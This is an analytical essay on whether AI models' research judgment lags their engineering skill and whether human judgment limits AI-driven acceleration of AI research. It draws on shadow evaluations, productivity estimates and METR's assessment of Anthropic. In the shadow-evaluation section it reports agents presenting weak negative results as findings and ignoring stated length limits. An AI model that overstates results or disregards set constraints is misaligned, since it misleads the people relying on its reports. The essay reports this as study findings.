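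In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) ran a similar-sounding test on Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using conceptual arguments that people had rated. Models may do poorly on such tests partly because they haven't been trained for them. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs, so developers could train models on the ratings. They can't do the same for a new evaluation until someone has judged it.

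### Research projects graded by the original authors

Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were no surprise. Kapoor had recently helped run a study of whole research projects, in which Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and web access. It couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been published. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

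The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers.

| What the authors graded | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring weaknesses in the agents' logs, three of them failures of research judgment. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. When reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They were also bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the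 first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

Both agents also used their resources poorly, leaving more than half of their model credit unspent, and both ignored strict limits on the length of the paper. A program can check a budget or a page count, so training on scored tasks could probably correct these faults. It would be harder to address the main complaints, which were that the agents chose data and experiments in an unprincipled way and drew conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

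The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which did better than the agents. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, but these reviewers also raised many of the specific problems that the study later identified. The models could therefore recognize much of what was wrong with a paper without being able to fix it. This counts against the idea that better learned judges are enough to automate research, because the agents already had useful criticism and couldn't use it well.

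Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. A system that succeeded half the time would fail both projects one time in four. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to matter. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the cause wasn't just one model or the software around it. But Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so these results may already be out of date. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

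### Choosing the next step

Models may be better at some of the smaller decisions in a research project than at running the whole project. Favaro and Clark describe a test in which a model proposes the next step at some moment in a real research session. At 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the human had made a mistake, one model's proposal was better than the human's choice 51% of the time, and a later model's was better 64% of the time. If the two results were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. At 127 moments where the human had chosen well, models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

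The 64% is easy to misread as showing that the model has better judgment than a researcher. An ordinary alternative will often beat a mistake, and nobody knows in advance which moments will turn out to be mistakes. If researchers choose badly at a share *e* of all moments and well at the rest, the model's overall win rate is

0.64*e* + 0.20(1 − *e*).

At *e* = 10%, the model would win 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if researchers chose badly at 68% of moments. The estimate is rough because many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. It may also understate the model's skill, since a proposal as good as the researcher's presumably doesn't count as a win.

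A researcher would therefore usually do worse by always following the model's advice, but one who could recognize the better of two proposals would gain whenever the model's was better, even when the original choice was already good. This evidence suggests that models are more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher.

### Letting agents choose the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, also let the agent choose the research question, which people had done in the shadow evaluations. In each run, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote at least twelve candidate questions about societal problems, and another model criticized the best five. The agent then chose a question, ran the study on a laptop, and wrote a paper within 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two more hours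 to revise it.

Fujimura reports all five runs of the final system, so the results don't depend on picking the best papers. The agents produced 77 candidate questions in nine fields, and every run ended with a complete paper whose numbers others can recompute. AI reviewers from two other model families rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop, which is usually easier to get into than the main conference.

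The agent's choice of question depended heavily on a few words in its instructions. During development, Fujimura told it to work in computer science, and in one run seven of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent seemed to be taking its topics from the limits on its own storage and computing time. In the next version, Fujimura replaced that instruction with a suggestion to consider societal problems, and 14 of 15 candidates were about those. The instructions had changed in other ways too, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

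By the final version, the agent followed a 2,400-word procedure for finding questions. The procedure capped the non-obviousness score the agent could give its first three ideas, and required it to revise or discard questions whose answers followed from definitions. Much of the judgment in the system was therefore Fujimura's.

These results don't contradict the shadow evaluations. The models were newer, the standard was lower, and no human expert graded the papers. The external reviewers also read only the finished papers, and Fujimura cites research showing that problems such as data leakage are much easier to find in logs and code. The study is decent evidence that an agent can choose a question it can answer, but weak evidence that the questions were worth asking, which experts or later researchers would have to establish. Fujimura also cites a study in which models' ideas seemed more novel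 than those of human experts, but lost that advantage once people carried them out.

### Results from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

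This pattern doesn't follow the division between checkable work and judgment. The agents usually failed at inference code, which a program can test and time, while watching a training run for problems can require some judgment. Real research work is probably hard partly because it involves large, complicated software, and better judgment alone wouldn't remove that difficulty. OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret this gap.

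Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. A model can speed up research without replacing researchers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

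### A constant lag or a widening gap

Models are worse at judgment than at checkable work, but they could still be improving at both equally fast. Suppose the time horizon on checkable tasks is *r* times the horizon on judgment tasks, and both double every *T* months. Judgment is then always

*T* log<sub>2</sub> *r*

months behind. With *r* = 8 and *T* = 3.6, the lag is about 11 months. A self-improvement loop would have to wait that long for models to acquire the judgment to match their current engineering skill, but it would get there without any new method.

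If the horizon on judgment tasks doubled only every 7.2 months, *r* would grow from 8 to about 81 in two years, and the lag would grow from 11 months to 23. People would then have to supply judgment for longer and longer projects. The comparison has to use ratios or months, because a gap in hours grows even when the lag is constant. For example, horizons of 16 hours and two hours are 14 hours apart, but after both double twice, they are 56 hours apart.

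The older evidence favors the view that judgment lags behind skill at checkable tasks by a constant amount. Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of tasks on a 16-point scale by counting features such as irreversible mistakes or the lack of a way to check one's work. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, after accounting for task length. But agents improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks. *the length of horizons*, an essay that discusses this result, describes it as very weak evidence because none of the tasks were very messy. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on the same scale. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code found only weak evidence that the gap between the two was growing.

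Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long on METR's tasks as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, real work is 18 or 19 months behind METR's tasks. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

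However, four months is only long enough for METR's horizon to double about once. Naam also estimates the horizons on METR's tasks from a broader index of AI capability instead of using direct measurements. Employees may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's difficulties with inference code also suggest that a growing gap on real work wouldn't necessarily be a gap in judgment.

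Pass-or-fail grades can also hide progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment whose code was far beyond what models could write in 2023. Each generation got a little further but still failed to reproduce the whole experiment. The essay suggests that judgment may be improving in the same way before it is noticeable in daily use. A project, like a long solution in which every step has to be right, can keep failing while each decision gets better. If a project needs ten good decisions in a row, raising the chance of each from 50% to 70% raises the success rate only from 0.1% to 3%, which a small study would probably miss.

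Repeated shadow evaluations could show whether models' judgment lags behind their engineering by a constant or growing amount. Every six months, researchers would give new unpublished questions to the latest models and to several older ones, whose results would show whether the new questions were harder. Experts would grade each decision without knowing which model or person had made it, and programs would score the engineering in the same projects. Researchers could then take the latest model's standard of judgment and calculate how many months earlier a model had reached the same standard in engineering. If that number stayed about the same over several generations, judgment would be improving as fast as engineering, but if it kept rising, judgment would be falling further behind.

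Such a study would be slow and expensive because each review takes experts days. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The study also wouldn't show whether practice on checkable tasks had caused any improvement in judgment. To test that, a company could train two copies of the same base model, give only one of them extra practice on scored tasks, and have experts compare the two models' research decisions.

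## Whether the work that needs human judgment sets the overall pace

While models lack good research judgment, people have to supply it, and the time this takes may limit how much faster AI research can go. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the limit. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

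times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 90 for writing code and running experiments and 10 for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the code and experiments 50 times faster, they take 1.8 hours and the whole project takes 11.8, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even if code and experiments took no time, the 10 hours of decisions would limit the speedup to 10 times. Doubling the AI's speed would raise the speedup only from 8.5 to 9.2 times, while halving the time for decisions instead would raise it to 14.7.

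### What Amdahl's law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, however cheap one part becomes. In practice, researchers can shift towards projects that need fewer decisions, and they can replace some judgment with cheap experiments. Someone who used to spend a day choosing which of five experiments to run may now run all five.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If one kind of work becomes *s* times faster, people use *s*<sup>*σ*</sup> times as much of it relative to the rest. At *σ* = 0 they never change the mix. At *σ* = 1, making code ten times faster leads them to use ten times as much code per decision. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard formula for the overall speedup, which in the symbols above is

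[*ps*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *p*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>,

or *s*<sup>*p*</sup> when *σ* = 1. Setting *σ* to 0 gives Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to the 100-hour project.

| Elasticity *σ* | Speedup when 90% of the work becomes 50 times faster | Highest possible speedup | Share of time then spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 8.5 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 100 | 44% |
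| 1 | 34 | No limit | 10% |
| 2 | 45 | No limit | 0.2% |

If *σ* is below 1, human judgment eventually stops a self-improvement loop from getting faster, but the speed limit can be far higher than the one in Amdahl's law. If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no speed limit.

Experiments can replace judgment only if there is enough computing power to run them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The researchers expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well computing power and research labor substitute for each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In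 one of its two models, they are close substitutes, and in the other they are complements, so the available data don't settle the question.

### Anthropic's productivity figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter, engineers merged on average eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality.

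In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for the company to publish the exact question and how long people took to answer it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff.

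People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. METR (2026) therefore asks survey respondents separately how much faster AI makes their tasks and how much more valuable work they produce.

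As Amdahl's law would suggest, human code review became a bottleneck once there was more code to read. Anthropic has partly automated review too, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, leaving the rest for people or other checks to find.

Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much faster the researchers became. If coding used to take half of their time and AI helped with nothing else, the estimated speedup at *σ* = 1 is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times. It only varies between 2.75 and 2.91 as *σ* goes from 0.5 to 2. But if the mix of work were completely fixed, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because the other work, which AI didn't speed up, would have had to grow in proportion. So either researchers do change the mix,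 or much of the new code contributes little.

Both are probably partly true. Kwa notes that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, and speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Longer code probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in only two quarters. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

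Making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up AI research by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, if computing power stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast (2.8<sup>0.55</sup>).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main public measure is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other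 ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new kind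 of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own view was similar, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, while its private estimate was just below a doubling.

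Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, argues that researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. Suppose that better methods and more training compute each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods, labor has to become nine times (3<sup>2</sup>) as productive.

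In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates four to nine for the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten today, because the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Kwa's lower estimate dates from July and covers only coding, so better models since then and AI help with other work could explain part of the difference.

Cotra means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. In the 100-hour project, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speedup only if code and experiments took no time. If Cotra is right, judgment must have been a smaller share of the work than in that example, or experiments and models must already be replacing some of that judgment.

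### What scores on checkable tasks can show

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it can't show directly whether models are getting better at judgment. But it is decent evidence that human judgment wasn't yet limiting progress on such tasks. To raise models' scores, people at Anthropic had to choose experiments and interpret the results. If their judgment had set the pace, the scores could hardly have risen almost twice as fast unless the supply of judgment had also nearly doubled, for example through hiring.

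However, a company can raise benchmark scores by concentrating on improvements that are quick to check, which need relatively few human decisions. The scores could keep rising at the faster rate while models got no better at choosing research problems. If the easily checked improvements ran out, progress would depend on judgment, which the index does not measure.

The estimate also compares only two periods, so a near-doubling of the rate could be a one-time gain. Compounding would require the rate to keep rising as models improved. Cotra thinks the rate could do so, and calculates that a simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also argues that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present rate, since each new idea takes more work to find.

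### The missing bottleneck

METR's redacted analysis found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects bottlenecks to matter more as companies use more agents. A researcher can get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar ideas, as Wen and colleagues' agents did when people gave them no directions. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the difficulty of doing research in parallel may matter much more if automation makes research labor grow very quickly.

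Lambert also thinks that agents are good at improving one score, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He adds that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, however good the models become. He therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. METR's result doesn't refute this, because progress could speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. Repeated increases in the rate would refute it.

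Ramez Naam makes a more quantitative case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimating that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself. If sustaining it requires each gain to produce another of equal size, each gain now produces one only 10% to 20% as large, and all the later gains together add 11% to 25% to the first. Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published more than a month later, weakens that argument but not the feedback estimate, because AI can speed up research considerably without making the process self-sustaining.

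Naam and Cotra agree that ideas get harder to find and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace of progress. They disagree about whether each improvement in AI adds enough research labor to speed progress up. METR's public evidence doesn't measure this directly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main argument concerns society as a whole, so fast progress inside one AI company doesn't contradict it. A company with a few thousand employees that builds its own tools can reorganize much faster than a health service or a court system. But AI companies are organizations too, and how they review code and allocate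 computing could slow their research.

### More code than results

The skeptics' case is stronger if much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa has noticed that people at METR generate a lot of barely useful code that they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

Suppose a software company wrote 2.8 times as much code but finished only 1.3 times as many useful improvements. The exponent on code in the formula for *σ* = 1 would then be about 0.25, half of what Kwa assumes for research. With that exponent, the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would make researchers 1.7 times as productive instead of 2.8 times. A large increase in coding can therefore add little when later steps don't speed up too.

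### Data that would narrow the dispute

Anthropic could make Kwa's estimate much more certain by publishing how its researchers divide their time. *σ* is close to 1 if coding still takes about half their time, but close to 0.5 if that share has fallen to about 17%. In the second case, the work that needs human judgment will eventually cap the overall pace. Figures for the value of the finished work would help separate useful code from the rest.

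Trials in which some developers work without AI have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that one such trial was missing tasks that developers expected AI to help with most, so its estimate was probably too low. A company could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same models and varying the other inputs. It would randomly assign research projects extra computing, extra researcher time, both or neither, and experts would grade the results without knowing the assignments. If extra computing alone helped about as much as extra researcher time, experiments would be replacing judgment. If computing helped much more when researchers also had extra time, judgment would be slowing the work.

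Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether that constraint was loosening. The company would also have to publish its rate of progress over several successive periods, including progress on open-ended work that experts grade. It would need to report the human hours and computing used in each period as well. If the rate kept rising while human hours stayed the same and computing grew no faster than before, AI progress would be compounding despite its dependence on human judgment.
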